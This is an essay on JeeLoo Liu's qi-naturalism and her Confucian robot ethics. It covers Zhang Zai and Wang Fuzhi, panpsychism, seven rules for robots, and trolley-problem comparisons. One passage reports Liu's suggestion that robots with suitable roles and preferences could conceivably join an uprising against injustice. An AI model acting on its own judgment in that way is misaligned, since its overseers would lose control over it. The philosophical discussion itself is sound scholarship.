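# JeeLoo Liu's Qi-Naturalism and Chinese Philosophy on Machine Minds

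## Qi in Zhang Zai and Wang Fuzhi, as Liu reads them

Qi-naturalism is a theory of nature that the philosopher JeeLoo Liu draws from Neo-Confucianism, the revival of Confucian philosophy that began in China in the eleventh century. It holds that everything in the world consists of one stuff, qi (氣), which moves by itself and has its own order, so the world needs no supernatural cause. The two main thinkers behind it are Zhang Zai (1020–1077) and Wang Fuzhi (1619–1692). If everything consists of qi, then both minds and machines do, which makes the theory relevant to artificial minds.

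Liu wrote a master's thesis at National Taiwan University in 1984 on Wang Fuzhi's notion of reason in history, and finished a doctorate at the University of Rochester in 1993 on individualism about mental content, the view that what a person thinks depends only on what is inside that person's head. Liu has pursued both interests since. *JeeLoo Liu, Ph. D*, the profile page at California State University, Fullerton, where Liu has taught since 2005, lists a 2001 paper on whether mental causes compete with physical ones and another from that year on whether history is predestined in Wang's cosmology. Liu's work on the ethics of robots came later. In *Neo-Confucianism*, Liu (2018) draws on both trainings to read eight Neo-Confucians with the tools of analytic philosophy, the mainly English-language tradition that emphasizes exact definition and explicit argument. The book came out in 2017 with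 a 2018 copyright date.

### Qi, yin and yang, and li

The word qi, pronounced "chi", originally meant breath. Translators have rendered it as cosmic energy, material force, vital energy and ether. Liu leaves it untranslated because no English word conveys its full meaning. The closest plain definition, which Liu takes from the historian Dainian Zhang, is the original material of all things, which exists before they have any form. But qi is always moving, and nothing has to push it.

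Yin and yang are the two forms of qi. Franklin Perkins explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphysics in Chinese Philosophy* that yang first meant the sunny south side of a mountain and yin the north side. Thinkers later extended yang to the bright and forceful, and yin to the obscure and yielding. Liu (2014), who defends qi theory as a form of naturalism in *Chinese Qi-Naturalism and Liberal Naturalism*, describes yin as negative energy and yang as positive energy. Outside philosophy, cooks balance yin foods against yang foods, and Chinese medicine studies the distribution of yin and yang in the body.

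Li (理), usually translated as "principle", began as a verb for carving jade. A carver has to study the veins in the stone, and as a noun the word came to mean those veins, then pattern and order generally. Neo-Confucians held that the universe has one li and that each particular thing also has its own. The word can mean the way a thing is or the way it ought to be.

Liu attributes six assumptions about qi to Neo-Confucians in general:

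1. The whole universe consists of qi in its two forms, yin and yang, which work against each other in constant motion.
2. Everything contains some of each. Nothing is pure yin or pure yang.
3. Qi condenses into material objects, and when an object breaks up, its qi becomes thin and formless again.
4. Qi may be pure or turbid, and this accounts for differences such as those between good and bad, or intelligent and not.
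5. Particular things differ both in the quality of their qi (lucid or opaque, light or dense) and in their mixture of yin and yang.
6. In the physical world qi does the causal work, and li does not.

The list is Liu's own reconstruction. Neo-Confucian authors rarely defined their categories precisely or argued strictly from premises to a conclusion, as Makeham (2010) warns in *Dao Companion to Neo-Confucian Philosophy*. Modern interpreters therefore have to do most of the defining. Some of the vagueness remains in Liu's version. Purity and turbidity look like physical properties, but they also rank qi morally, and it is hard to see how anyone could tell clear qi from turbid except by the character of the person it makes up.

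The Neo-Confucians disagreed about what role is left for li if qi causes everything that happens. Some thought li was an abstract order imposed on the physical world, while others thought it was the order qi already has.

### Zhang Zai's cycle

Zhang began with formless qi, which he called the Great Vacuity (taixu 太虛), a name from the Daoist classic *Zhuangzi*. He insisted that it exists although nobody can see it. He was arguing against Buddhists, who held, on David Elstein's account in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zhang Zai (Chang Tsai, 1020—1077)*, that since everything changes, nothing has an essence and the world of things is unreal. Zhang replied that change proves reality: everything real consists of qi, and qi always changes, so anything real must change. This doesn't refute the Buddhists, because it shows only that real things change, which leaves open whether changing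 things are real. His opponents also had no reason to accept the first premise, that everything real consists of qi.

Some of the formless qi then condenses into liquids or solids with new properties, which is how rocks, trees and people come about. Zhang compared this to water freezing into ice, which is still water. Qi has a yin tendency to condense and a yang tendency to disperse.

When a thing passes away, its qi disperses and rejoins the Great Vacuity, and the process starts again. Qi itself never comes into being or perishes. In a passage that Perkins quotes, Zhang says that the Vacuity must consist of qi, that qi must gather into things, and that things must dissolve. No Heaven with a will of its own sets the cycle going. Zhang based his metaphysics on the *Classic of Changes* (*Yijing*), and he interpreted the ghosts and spirits in it as qi extending from the Vacuity and receding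 into it. On this view, formed and formless qi are equally real. Individuals such as parents and children are essential to Confucianism, and Perkins points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that this view let Zhang reaffirm their importance.

Zhang thought everything was made of qi, and he explained why one person is generous and another mean by the quality of their qi. Each person receives a particular endowment, a "physical nature", which makes some people bigger, some kinder, some wiser. The cycle of qi is necessary, but a person's endowment is a matter of luck, because qi gathers without aim. At one point Zhang wrote that the moral capacities can work when clear yang qi predominates, while material desires dominate when turbid yin qi does. Elstein finds it unclear whether Zhang thought all yang qi was clear and all yin qi turbid, and elsewhere Zhang seems to attach no moral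 weight to yin and yang.

Zhang held that people can improve on their luck through study and ritual, which transform all of a person's qi except the qi that fixes the length of life. Study and ritual also bring out an "original nature", good and unchanging, which everyone has from the Great Vacuity. It is not obvious how this nature can be unchanging, since Zhang had also said that everything is qi and that qi always changes. Elstein, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that Zhang identified the original nature with the undifferentiated qi of the Vacuity, but adds that Zhang was not very clear about it.

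### Wang Fuzhi puts li inside qi

Li plays only a small part in Zhang's account. He seems to have used the word for the pattern in which qi condenses and disperses, and for the pattern that moral actions should fit. Zhu Xi (1130–1200) complained that qi alone could not explain the workings of the universe. He and Cheng Yi (1033–1107), the other leading figure of the Cheng–Zhu school, gave li a far higher place. They held that each thing has its own li and ought to live up to it, and that all these li are ultimately one, as a single moon appears in many rivers and lakes. The highest li, in their view, is the principle of the highest good. Zhu Xi granted that li exists within qi and would have nothing to adhere to without it, but he said that if one had to trace their origin, li came before qi.

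Wang Fuzhi, six centuries after Zhang, rejected that ranking. He wrote that li is the li of qi, that neither comes before the other, and that no li exists outside qi. Li, for him, is a regularity in how yin and yang behave. As one expands the other withdraws, but neither process is ever complete, so yin and yang always occur together. Nothing imposes this regularity on qi. Liu translates the Cheng–Zhu position into a modern question, whether eternal laws of nature drive the universe. In those terms, Wang's li is closer to a description of what qi does than to a law that drives it, although he also thought that qi could not do otherwise.

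Wang concluded that no way of being a father exists before there is a child, and no way of being an elder brother before there is a younger one. As new objects and relationships come into the world, so do the norms for them. Wang also dropped the distinction Zhang had kept between formless qi as the fundamental state of the world and concrete things as its functioning. He held that neither exists apart from the other and that there is no deeper layer behind concrete things.

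Wang argued that people and animals have different natures. Cheng Yi and Zhu Xi had held that they share one nature and differ in the qi that embodies it, but if li is only the order of qi, then different qi means a different nature. And because qi never stops changing, nobody's nature can be complete at birth, a thesis Liu calls the daily renewal of human nature. People keep receiving qi from their surroundings, make decisions and act on them, and what they do repeatedly becomes part of what they are. In Wang's example, someone who has never tasted puffer fish will not have a strong desire to eat it, because experience creates that desire.

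Liu's summary in *Neo-Confucianism* emphasises that moral essence becomes more perfect day by day. But in Wang's account of habit, repeated practice can also spoil a nature that was good to begin with. Wang also wrote that human qi is good and that of dogs and cattle is not, because yin and yang combine in many ways and not every combination can be good. This explanation mostly restates the difference.

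Zhang Zai and Wang Fuzhi agree that a person forms when thin, formless qi gathers into a body, without any new stuff entering the world. Someone who happens to receive a fortunate share of qi is quick to learn. Zhang and Wang disagree about how a person's nature develops after birth. For Zhang, she keeps the physical nature she started with, except where study and ritual change it, and any goodness she reaches was present underneath from the start. Wang also credits her with inborn moral feelings, such as compassion, but he counts the fresh qi she receives, her choices and her habits as part of her nature too, so it continues to develop throughout her life. At death, the qi of her body scatters and her physical nature ends. The qi remains and will enter other things, but nothing in either account suggests that she survives in them. Zhu Xi could say that the principle (li) of humanity never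 depended on her, whereas Wang could speak only of the order in the qi that made her up.

### Old texts in analytic terms

Zhang and Wang did not call themselves naturalists, and Zhu Xi did not call himself a "normative realist", which is Liu's label for him. In the preface, Liu disclaims any suggestion that Neo-Confucians embraced contemporary doctrines. Liu uses modern vocabulary to show that their ideas grew out of concerns people still share, so that a reader can take them up in a different age. Liu had taken the same approach in an earlier textbook, *An Introduction to Chinese Philosophy*, whose reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* welcomed its use of the "microscope and scalpel of contemporary analytic philosophy".

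Some Chinese scholars vehemently object to explaining Chinese thought through Western concepts, arguing that this forces it into a foreign framework and maims its essence. Xiaogan Liu calls the practice "reversed matching of meaning" (*fanxiang geyi* 反向格義). JeeLoo Liu replies that the objection rests on a philosophical nationalism that treats Chinese philosophy as intelligible only to Chinese readers. She argues that Western terms need not distort a text if the interpretation stays true to it, and that the comparison then helps outsiders understand it. In an earlier paper, *Reconstructing Chinese Metaphysics* (2011), she likewise called for a reconstruction that recognises what is distinctive in the Chinese worldview. Perkins takes a similar position. He calls the worry about European terms legitimate but sees a greater danger in ignoring what Chinese philosophy could contribute to metaphysics.

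Liu's reply depends mostly on its "if", the condition that an interpretation stays true to the text. That has to be checked term by term, and with qi the results are mixed. Many scholars in China have called Wang Fuzhi a materialist. Liu rejects the label because matter in the traditional sense is inert while qi moves itself, and because Wang's qi has a moral side that no reduction to physics would capture. Here, analytic care about definitions removes a Western category that Chinese commentators had themselves applied. The terms "constituent" and "stuff" are harder to defend. *Mou Zongsan and Tang Junyi on Zhang Zai's and Wang Fuzhi's Philosophies* (2011) presents a rival reading in which Zhang and Wang think in terms of force, not substance. If that is right, asking what things are made of already biases the answer. However, the rival reading is modeled on Leibniz, so it also relies on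 a European comparison.

Song (2019), in a review of *Neo-Confucianism*, ranks the book among the greatest accomplishments of recent decades in English-language work on Neo-Confucian thinkers. Song thinks Liu is especially strong on Zhang Zai and Wang Fuzhi, who take up five of the book's twelve chapters, but is less satisfied with Liu's treatment of Zhu Xi. Liu argues that Zhu Xi's separation of li from qi leaves li "causally inert and ontologically irrelevant". Song accepts this criticism of Zhu Xi's late writings, which mix two meanings of li, but not of his whole approach. Zhu Xi had earlier treated li simply as the patterns in the movement of qi, a position not far from Wang's.

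Song also suspects that analytic training makes Liu prefer clear-cut verdicts. Neo-Confucians argued sometimes about how things are and sometimes about how to cultivate oneself, and Song thinks some of their fiercest disputes were about self-cultivation, between people who largely agreed on the theory. Song's example is the quarrel between the schools of Zhu Xi and Wang Yangming (1472–1529), who located li in the mind. Wang Fuzhi's disagreement with Zhu Xi is harder to explain as a dispute about practice, because "li is prior" is a statement about how things are, and Wang Fuzhi flatly denied it.

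## Whether qi is natural, and whether it is mental

If li is only the order that qi already has, as Wang Fuzhi held, then nothing outside nature has to give the world its order. Liu defends qi theory as a form of naturalism largely for this reason. Before Liu, the historian of science Joseph Needham had called the ancient yin-yang thinkers naturalists of an organic kind, as Fung recounts in *Naturalism in Ancient China* (2009). Liu adds an argument about how broadly naturalism should be defined.

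### The argument of 2014

In *Chinese Qi-Naturalism and Liberal Naturalism*, Liu argues as follows:

1. Qi cosmology posits no supernatural or transcendent realm. The universe begins as formless qi, already full of energy, with no such realm before it.
2. Naturalists have still not accepted it, because nobody has a working reduction of qi terms to the terms of contemporary physics.
3. That test comes from scientific naturalism, the dominant view, on which only what the natural sciences describe, or what reduces to it, is real or explanatory. This is too narrow for a theory of nature.
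4. Liberal naturalism is a better conception. It allows an explanation to be naturalistic without being reducible to physical terms.
5. Under liberal naturalism, qi theory qualifies. Liu makes this case by tracing how qi cosmology developed in China.

A reduction matches the terms of an older theory with those of a newer one. In notes on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, Liu gives the example of heat, which turned out to be the kinetic energy of molecules. Nobody has done the same for yin and yang. Liu's description of them as "negative and positive energy" is not a reduction, because energy in physics is a quantity that physicists measure and does not come in two opposed kinds that every stone contains in some proportion.

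Liu is right that a theory can be naturalistic even if it doesn't reduce to physics. Economists explain inflation by interest rates and expectations. We can't restate that explanation in terms of particles, but nobody thinks inflation is supernatural. The comparison supports qi less than it seems to, though, because a theory of inflation doesn't compete with physics. A theory of qi is about what stones and rivers consist of, and physicists already have a detailed and well-tested account of that. A qi theorist has to explain how the two accounts fit together, even if neither reduces to the other.

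### Whether Zhang Zai posited something transcendent

The claim that qi cosmology has no transcendent realm has good general support. In *Chinese Metaphysics and Its Problems*, the 2015 anthology that includes Liu's next paper on qi, Li and Perkins grant that Chinese thinkers distinguished what has form from what is formless. But because both are qi, Li and Perkins treat the two "realms" as two conceptions of one existence.

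Scholars of Zhang Zai disagree about whether this holds for him. From the 1950s, scholars in China put qi at the top of Zhang's system and classified him as a materialist. Lin (2020), in *Zhang Zai's Neo-Confucian Guiding Principle and the Positioning of His Material Force*, blames this reading on the Soviet party secretary Andrei Zhdanov. Between 1949 and 1956, Chinese academics adopted Zhdanov's definition of the history of philosophy as their highest principle, which made classifying past thinkers their main task. Many later scholars dropped the materialist label but still treated qi as the basic substance.

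A bad origin does not make a reading wrong, but Lin also argues from four sentences in which Zhang defines Heaven, the Way, the nature of things and the mind. Heaven comes from the Great Vacuity, the Way from the transformation of qi, and nature from the unity of the Vacuity and qi. Qi is not among the four things defined. Zhang wrote them to explain the opening of the *Doctrine of the Mean*, a Confucian classic, and that opening starts from Heaven and does not mention qi. Lin adds that Zhang always uses "unity" for the joining of different things. If the Vacuity were qi, nature would be the unity of qi with qi, which would be an empty definition. Lin concludes that the Vacuity is transcendent and that qi only supplies the materials.

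This would damage Liu's argument more than the materialist reading does, because it puts something transcendent above qi. However, it is hard to reconcile with Zhang's statement that the Vacuity must consist of qi. His "unity" could join two states of one stuff, like ice floating in water. Brook Ziporyn instead holds that qi and the Vacuity both depend on something more basic, which Zhang called the Great Harmony. Adler (2015), in a review of *Chinese Metaphysics and Its Problems*, was not convinced, and still takes qi to be primary as long as it is not thought of as static. The texts favour Liu on this point, though Zhang's wording allows the other readings.

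"Naturalism" describes the content of Zhang's theory better than his method. *Confucianism in and for the Modern World*, an essay that objects to finding too much system in historical Confucians, points out that none of the influential ones asked whether natural science could confirm the entities they posited.

### How much liberal naturalism lets in

"Nothing supernatural" is a weak test. Nineteenth-century vitalists, who believed in a life force within nature, would pass it, and so would an astrologer who thinks that planets influence character by some natural means. Liberal naturalism needs a further condition to exclude such views.

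Panpsychism, the view that mind or something mind-like is a basic feature of the world and is found throughout it, faces the same demand. *Should panpsychists be supernaturalists?* (Buckareff, 2023) describes how three philosophers sympathetic to panpsychism have responded. David Chalmers requires that everything follow from a network of basic properties and laws, and that the theory agree with all the results of contemporary science. Thomas Nagel would accept a hypothesis about mind, like one about any other theoretical entity, if it explained the data best, and would consider it better confirmed the more data it explained. Galen Strawson wants inquiry to follow the methods of the natural sciences as far as possible. None of them thinks that physics could describe everything, so all three are liberal naturalists in Liu's sense, but they set stricter conditions than Liu does for counting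 something as natural.

Qi theory only partly meets these conditions. Its basic claim that everything consists of one self-moving stuff contradicts nothing in physics. But Neo-Confucians also explained intelligence by the purity of a person's qi, and geneticists and psychologists have competing explanations supported by data. Zhang described qi's tendencies to condense and disperse, but gave no laws for calculating, for example, when water will freeze. It is hard to think of an observation that would count against his theory. Liu could drop the explanation of intelligence and keep the monism, but the remaining theory would be compatible with science mainly because it predicts so little.

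### What qi might explain that physics does not

Liu's 2015 chapter, "In Defense of Chinese Qi-Naturalism", still offers a reason to use the concept of qi. It distinguishes scientific, liberal and humanistic naturalism, then traces qi from the Daoists Laozi and Zhuangzi through the *Huainanzi*, a compendium of the second century BCE, to Xiong Shili in the twentieth century and a few living philosophers. On Adler's account, Liu concludes that qi-naturalism is valuable for explaining how mental phenomena emerge without reducing them to something else. It can do this because the concept of qi covered matter, energy, mind and spirit from the beginning.

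To say that mind emerges usually means that it arises from something that lacked it. If qi was mental all along, nothing mental had to emerge. Otherwise, Liu still has to explain how mind comes about, and using an ancient word that covers both the physical and the mental does not explain that.

Norms are the other candidate. David Hume argued that no statement about what is the case entails a statement about what ought to be. The subtitle of Liu's *The Is-Ought Correlation in Neo-Confucian Qi-Realism* (2011) states the opposing thesis, that normative facts exist in natural states of qi. In *Neo-Confucianism*, Liu calls the general position "moralistic naturalism", the view that the natural world has good attributes that people should emulate. Sun, rain and fertile soil sustain life, and although hurricanes destroy it, the seasons rotate and life continues. Confucians concluded from this that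 human beings have a mission to help sustain life.

The conclusion does not follow from the observation. Smallpox sustained itself for centuries, but nobody had a duty to help it. Liu's own terms allow a distinction between fact and duty, since she suggests that li generally describes how things are while dao, the Way, prescribes how they should be, and that in this sense only humans possess dao. She adds that Neo-Confucians did not keep the two words strictly apart. The thesis is more believable for relationships than for weather. If the norms of fatherhood come into the world with the child, as Wang held, then the natural fact that the child depends on the father does seem to bring an obligation with it. But someone could accept every fact about the child and still deny the obligation. Liu knows this difficulty well, since in 2023 she published a critical examination of Yong Huang's claim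 that Zhu Xi's ethics survives Hume's challenge.

### Whether qi can cause anything

Physical causes seem to be enough to explain physical events, which is a problem for giving qi a causal role in the physical world. When someone touches a hot stove, nerve signals and muscle contractions account for the movement of the hand. If qi is a further cause, it contributes nothing to that movement.

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim pressed a similar objection against nonreductive materialists, who believe that all objects are ultimately physical but that psychological properties are real and irreducible. Kim argued that such properties are causally irrelevant and that physical explanations exclude psychological ones. Liu replied in a 2001 paper, *A Nonreductionist's Solution to Kim's Explanatory Exclusion Problem*. That debate concerns the mental properties of physical things, whereas qi is what the things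 themselves consist of. A qi monist can therefore answer more simply that the nerve signals are qi in motion, so there is no second cause to compete with them.

That answer works, but physicists and qi theorists would then be describing the same causes, and the word "qi" would add nothing to the description of the hand. The objection also applies to the moral side of qi. Suppose that someone acts generously because her qi is clear. Either clarity is a physical feature of her body, which it should be possible to find, or it is something extra, which isn't needed to explain why her hand moves.

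In *Neo-Confucianism and Physicalism*, a guest essay on a Chinese philosophy blog, Awalt-Conley (2016) drops the claim that qi has causal power. Awalt-Conley suggests that causality in the scientific sense belongs only to inert physical things, so applying it to qi would be a category mistake. On this view, qi instead has a looser kind of agency. An example is "morning qi", the invigorating feel of a morning, which arises from the changing light, the birds and people wishing each other good morning. Birds chirp because it is morning, but their chirping is also part of what makes it morning. Awalt-Conley borrows from the sociologist Bruno Latour the idea that many agents who already cooperate can come to act as one larger agent. The larger agent never makes a bird do anything that the bird's own agency could not explain.

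This account is compatible with physics, but it is no longer Liu's theory. If morning qi arises from birds, light and people, it cannot be what they consist of. The difference may come partly from the sources, because Awalt-Conley draws on the Cheng–Zhu school rather than on Zhang or Wang.

### Zhang Zai's definition of mind

The last of Zhang's four sentences, as translated in Lin's paper, reads "in the unity of the nature and consciousness, there is the mind". Confucians and Buddhists of Zhang's time tended to equate mind with consciousness (*zhijue* 知覺), but Zhang thought consciousness was only one part of mind. The other part is nature. Everything has a nature, but nature by itself is not conscious, so a stone has a nature but no mind.

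Lin takes the nature in this sentence to be Zhang's "original nature", since a person's physical nature may be defective and is a poor guide for consciousness. On this reading, a mind is both moral and cognitive, and what a person knows through her moral nature governs the rest of her thinking. Zhang derives nature from the Vacuity and qi in the previous sentence, but he does not explain here where consciousness comes from. If everything is qi, consciousness must be something that qi does under certain conditions, which Zhang does not state here.

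The idea of a mind in which feeling, knowing and moral sense belong together also underlies Liu's exchange with the American philosopher Michael Slote. In *A Sentimentalist Theory of the Mind* (2014), Slote argues that all thought and action involve emotion, and that this is a conceptual truth, not just a fact about how human brains happen to work. He thinks the Chinese tendency to avoid rigid distinctions between thought and emotion partly anticipates this view. In a lecture at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, *Emotion East and West*, he called the ancient Confucian Mencius a pure sentimentalist, because the four "sprouts" from which Mencius thought virtue grows are emotional reactions.

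Liu replied to Slote in a 2020 chapter whose title contrasts "a Neo-Confucian unified theory of the mind" with his. Her book suggests where they might differ. Liu lists Mencius's four sprouts as compassion, shame, deference and "the sense of right and wrong", and the last looks at least partly like judgment. She also reads Wang Fuzhi as basing morality on moral sentiments, emotions, desires, volition and reflection. Such a theory gives emotion a large role without making it a defining feature of everything mental. But the unity in question is among faculties within one person, so it does not bear on whether the qi in a stone has any mental life.

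### Panpsychism, neutral stuff or matter

Liu's qi-naturalism is easy to confuse with panpsychism because both can be described as naturalistic, non-reductive ontologies, which is how Brüntrup, Göcke and Jaskolla (2020) introduce panpsychism. The best-known modern argument for panpsychism, which Nagel gave in 1979, helps to separate them. As Buckareff presents it, Nagel's premises are that organisms are complex material systems, that they really have mental properties, that physical properties alone do not imply these, and that a complex system has no properties its parts cannot account for. Nagel concluded that the basic stuff must already have mental properties. Someone who thinks that mind emerges, as Liu does on Adler's account, would normally reject the last premise, so the argument would give her no reason to be a panpsychist.

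She would also avoid the combination problem, the most serious problem for panpsychists according to *Panpsychism and Cosmopsychism*. If every particle in a brain has some faint experience, panpsychists have to explain how billions of these experiences combine into a single experience, such as one person's headache. Cosmopsychists avoid this problem by starting with the universe as a whole, but they then have to derive many separate minds from that whole. A qi monist who did think that qi was mental would probably be closer to the cosmopsychists, because Zhang's qi is a formless whole that gathers into people, not a collection of tiny subjects.

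Zhang's definition of mind counts against reading him this way, since it makes nature, but not consciousness, universal. An example from Ziporyn, which a reader quoted in the comments on Awalt-Conley's essay, supports a similar point about li. Rotten wood has the li to produce smoke when it burns, but it has no living impulse or intention to produce anything.

Neutral monism is a closer match. In Nagel's later version, mental and physical properties both reduce to a more fundamental kind that explains them both. Awalt-Conley describes qi as "psychophysical stuff" that fits neither half of the Western division between spirit and matter. Following the philosopher Val Plumwood, Awalt-Conley argues that physicalists inherited their idea of matter from that division, in which matter is what remains once spirit is taken away, lifeless and moved only from outside. Li and Perkins add that the division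 between mind and body was never an issue in Chinese philosophy. Qi would then be neutral by default, because Chinese philosophers had not divided the world into mind and matter. But a neutral monist still has to explain how the neutral stuff gives rise to experience, and calling qi "psychophysical" names the result without explaining it.

The Jesuit missionary Giulio Aleni (1582–1649) thought that no such account could succeed. He wrote in Chinese to defend the existence of the soul, and a summary in EACS (2016), the abstracts of a European conference on Chinese studies, lists several of his arguments against qi philosophy. One is that if mind and body were both qi, a person's mental condition would always match their bodily condition, but it does not. The argument is weak as it stands, because things made of the same stuff can be in different conditions, as when a person has a strong heart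 and a bad knee.

Qi could still count as material if materialism is defined loosely enough. Liu rejects materialism partly because matter was traditionally considered inert, but a materialist today need not think of it that way. The moral side of qi is a larger obstacle. Even calling a view physicalist doesn't rule out that everything is experiential, since Strawson calls his own view physicalist and thinks that all concrete reality is probably experiential.

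Pierfrancesco Basile (2023) explicitly compares contemporary panpsychism with Chinese natural philosophy in *Converging Outlooks?*, and the question mark in the title leaves open whether they converge. Liu's chapter in the same volume is about Huayan Buddhism and its view of reality. Panpsychism does not appear in any title on Liu's publication list, in the abstract of the 2014 paper, or in the preface and introduction of *Neo-Confucianism*, and Adler does not mention it in summarising the 2015 chapter. Those texts support reading qi as a single stuff that is not reducible to the terms of physics and from which minds emerge. On this view, some arrangements of qi have minds and others do not, but the theory does not yet have a rule for telling which.

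## What Liu says about robots

In her papers on robots, Liu asks how a robot ought to behave and what its designers would have to build into it. She draws her answers mainly from Confucius, Mencius and Xunzi, who lived more than a thousand years before Zhang Zai. She does not look for a rule to determine which arrangements of qi have minds, though such a rule would also settle whether a robot could have one.

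Hou (侯, 2022) reports in *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について*, a Japanese-language survey of AI ethics in China, that the main paper began as a conference talk in Hong Kong in 2017 and that a Chinese journal published a translation in 2018. In 2019, Carnegie Corporation of New York awarded Liu a fellowship for the project. The English version, Liu's *Confucian robotic ethics* (2023), has seven rules for robots, up from three in the 2018 version.

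### What makes a machine a moral agent

An artificial moral agent is a machine built to act on moral considerations, whether or not it is conscious. Liu adopts a stricter description from the machine ethicists Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, in which the machine has moral principles of its own, reasons from them and justifies its actions by appealing to them. A military drone programmed to hold fire near civilians would not qualify, because its designers did the moral thinking in advance.

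The Andersons' description does not require the machine to feel anything. Liu grants that robots cannot have the inborn moral sentiments that Mencius found in human beings, and she leaves open whether they could truly think as humans do. She argues that if robots have Confucian precepts built in, their "functional ethics can qualify them as moral agents, albeit artificial". She does not define "functional ethics", but the phrase seems to mean that a robot's principles produce consistent conduct in unforeseen situations, as character does in a person.

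Designers could program a robot's moral principles, or they could let the robot work them out from feedback, as a child does. Liu wants to combine these methods by giving the robot a few preset traits and a large databank of what virtuous people have done, then letting it learn from there. She sets the engineering aside and calls her critique largely conceptual.

### Precepts from the *Analects*

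Confucius taught virtues, not rules, and Liu admits that turning the *Analects*, the collection of his sayings, into rules takes a liberal interpretation. Her seven rules, in paraphrase, are:

1. Loyalty (*zhong*): a robot must above all fulfil its assigned role.
2. Reciprocity (*shu*): it must not inflict on people what they least want if it has other options.
3. Trustworthiness (*xin*): it must speak and act in a way that deserves trust.
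4. Righteousness (*yi*): it must judge each situation flexibly and do what suits it best.
5. Humility (*gong*): it must be humble in speech and manner.
6. Respectfulness (*jing*): it must respect its task and the person it is talking to.
7. Humanity (*ren*): it must help people who ask for help in becoming morally better, unless this would violate loyalty or reciprocity, and it must refuse to help with immoral projects.

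Liu uses "loyalty" to mean loyalty to a role rather than to a master. She puts it first because she thinks potentially very powerful machines should have narrow jobs. A self-driving car's job is to keep its driver safe, so it should not swerve into a tree to save a school bus. A health-care robot should not decide that a patient's life is no longer worth preserving, or help a patient die, even if the patient asks.

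Liu leaves out filial piety, the devotion of children to parents, although it is central to Confucian ethics. She argues that it belongs to the human family and that a robot devoted exclusively to its designer could be very dangerous.

Reciprocity poses a particular problem for machines, because Confucius told people not to do to others what they would not want for themselves, and a robot doesn't want anything. Liu proposes programming in a scale of human preferences, using a design from Hilary Putnam's 1967 paper "The Nature of Mental States". The machine would rank outcomes, learn from experience and have "pain sensors" that signal damage to its body. It would assign a strongly negative value to those signals and a negative value to harm done to people.

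Putnam, however, offered these features as part of an account of what pain is. If he was right, a robot built to follow Liu's reciprocity rule might be able to suffer. Liu borrows the design to give robots preferences and does not discuss whether they could suffer.

The scale also makes the rule less protective than it looks. Liu says people may rank radical injustice as worse than physical harm, and concludes that robots with the right role and preferences could conceivably join an uprising against such injustice.

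### One dilemma in four designs

Liu uses the trolley problem to compare her rules with three rival designs, based on Immanuel Kant's ethics, on utilitarianism and on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a robot can pull a lever to divert it onto another track, where it will kill one person.

Liu thinks a Kantian robot would probably do nothing. Kant held that people should act only on principles they could will as universal laws and never treat anyone merely as a means. Pulling the lever does not use the one person as a means, so the robot has to determine whether its choice could be a law for all robots. Liu thinks it would need either an enormous databank of consequences or human intuition to do that.

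Part of this difficulty comes from Liu's wording. Kant's test applies to the principle behind an act, but Liu applies it to the chosen option, so her Kantian robot has to calculate consequences. Her claim that machines lack the necessary intuition is also out of date, since language models trained on human writing now readily give verdicts on such cases. She has better evidence that Asimov's first law leads to paralysis. The law forbids a robot to harm a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm, so it rules out both pulling the lever and leaving it alone. Alan Winfield and colleagues built a robot to keep other robots, which stood in for people, from falling into a hole. It succeeded when one was in danger, but with two in danger it dithered in almost half the trials and lost both.

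A utilitarian robot pulls the lever at once, because it must choose whatever does the most good or prevents the greater harm. Liu worries about a variant in which the robot stands on a footbridge and can stop the trolley only by pushing a heavy man in front of it. Most people who would pull the lever would not push the man, but a utilitarian robot would, because it lacks the inhibitions that stop human utilitarians from fully following their theory. Liu also cites a study of self-driving cars, in which participants approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives but preferred not to ride in one. This is evidence about what people will buy, but it does not show that such a car would act wrongly.

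Liu's Confucian robot considers its job first. In the trolley problem, if it is the trolley driver or a railway worker, its duty is to cause the least harm it can, so it pulls the lever. If it is a passer-by, its role doesn't require it to act and reciprocity counts against killing, so it lets the five people die. Whatever its role, it never pushes the man off the footbridge.

Liu defends the passer-by's inaction on practical grounds. She thinks we would want self-regulating machines to hold back when action and inaction both lead to harm. This is a sensible precaution while nobody trusts the machines' judgment, but it is not obviously Confucian. Mencius wrote that anyone who saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and compassion, and he did not limit this to people with a particular role. Hou reports that the philosopher Fang Xudong used this example against the 2018 version,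 arguing that a robot that puts its role first may be indifferent to morality.

The footbridge verdict has a different problem. It doesn't follow from the order of the rules. In Liu's scenario the robot is a safety inspector, whose job is presumably to prevent deaths on the track. Since loyalty comes first, the rules seem to favour pushing. Liu needs reciprocity to outweigh loyalty on the footbridge, yet she lets the driver's role outweigh reciprocity at the lever. The rule of righteousness might resolve this, since it requires the robot to do whatever suits the situation, but then the robot's judgment would decide the case instead of the ranking.

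### Ersatz emotions

Since 2020 Liu has argued that moral robots need something like emotion. In a 2021 conference paper on social robots, she calls for both emotional intelligence and "ersatz emotions". A robot with emotional intelligence recognises what people feel and responds appropriately. An ersatz emotion would be a state of the robot itself that does what an emotion does, whether or not the robot feels it. A sad face or a soothing voice would not be enough. For example, a robot that has misled a patient might have ersatz shame, which would make it less likely to do so again.

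Liu bases this on a version of moral functionalism adopted from the philosopher Don Howard. The theory defines an agent's moral decision by how the decision depends on present input, earlier decisions and the agent's other moral states. It also holds that ethical properties depend on natural ones, so two agents could not differ morally without differing in some natural respect. This resembles Liu's claim that normative facts exist in natural states of qi, but in the robot paper the relevant natural facts are about how the machine works.

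In designing robots, Liu starts from the four moral sentiments that Mencius called sprouts, which include compassion. She considers empathy, where many designers would start, the wrong sentiment to build in. Di Toro (2026), in *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool*, asks whether anyone could give empathy to beings that have no feeling. The same question applies to compassion, and Liu's answer has to be that the robot gets a working substitute.

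Xunzi offers a model that depends less on inborn feeling. He thought that people are born fond of profit and that any goodness they have comes from deliberate effort. Cal State Fullerton's list of Liu's publications includes a 2021 article in Chinese on how to apply Xunzi's virtue ethics to robots. Xunzi's view suits robots in that they have no good nature to start from and must acquire all their virtue. But his training works by restraining selfish desires, which a robot lacks unless someone installs them. Designers could combine Mencius's sentiments with Xunzi's training by presetting the sentiments in a robot and then training it to apply them.

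### Asking the public

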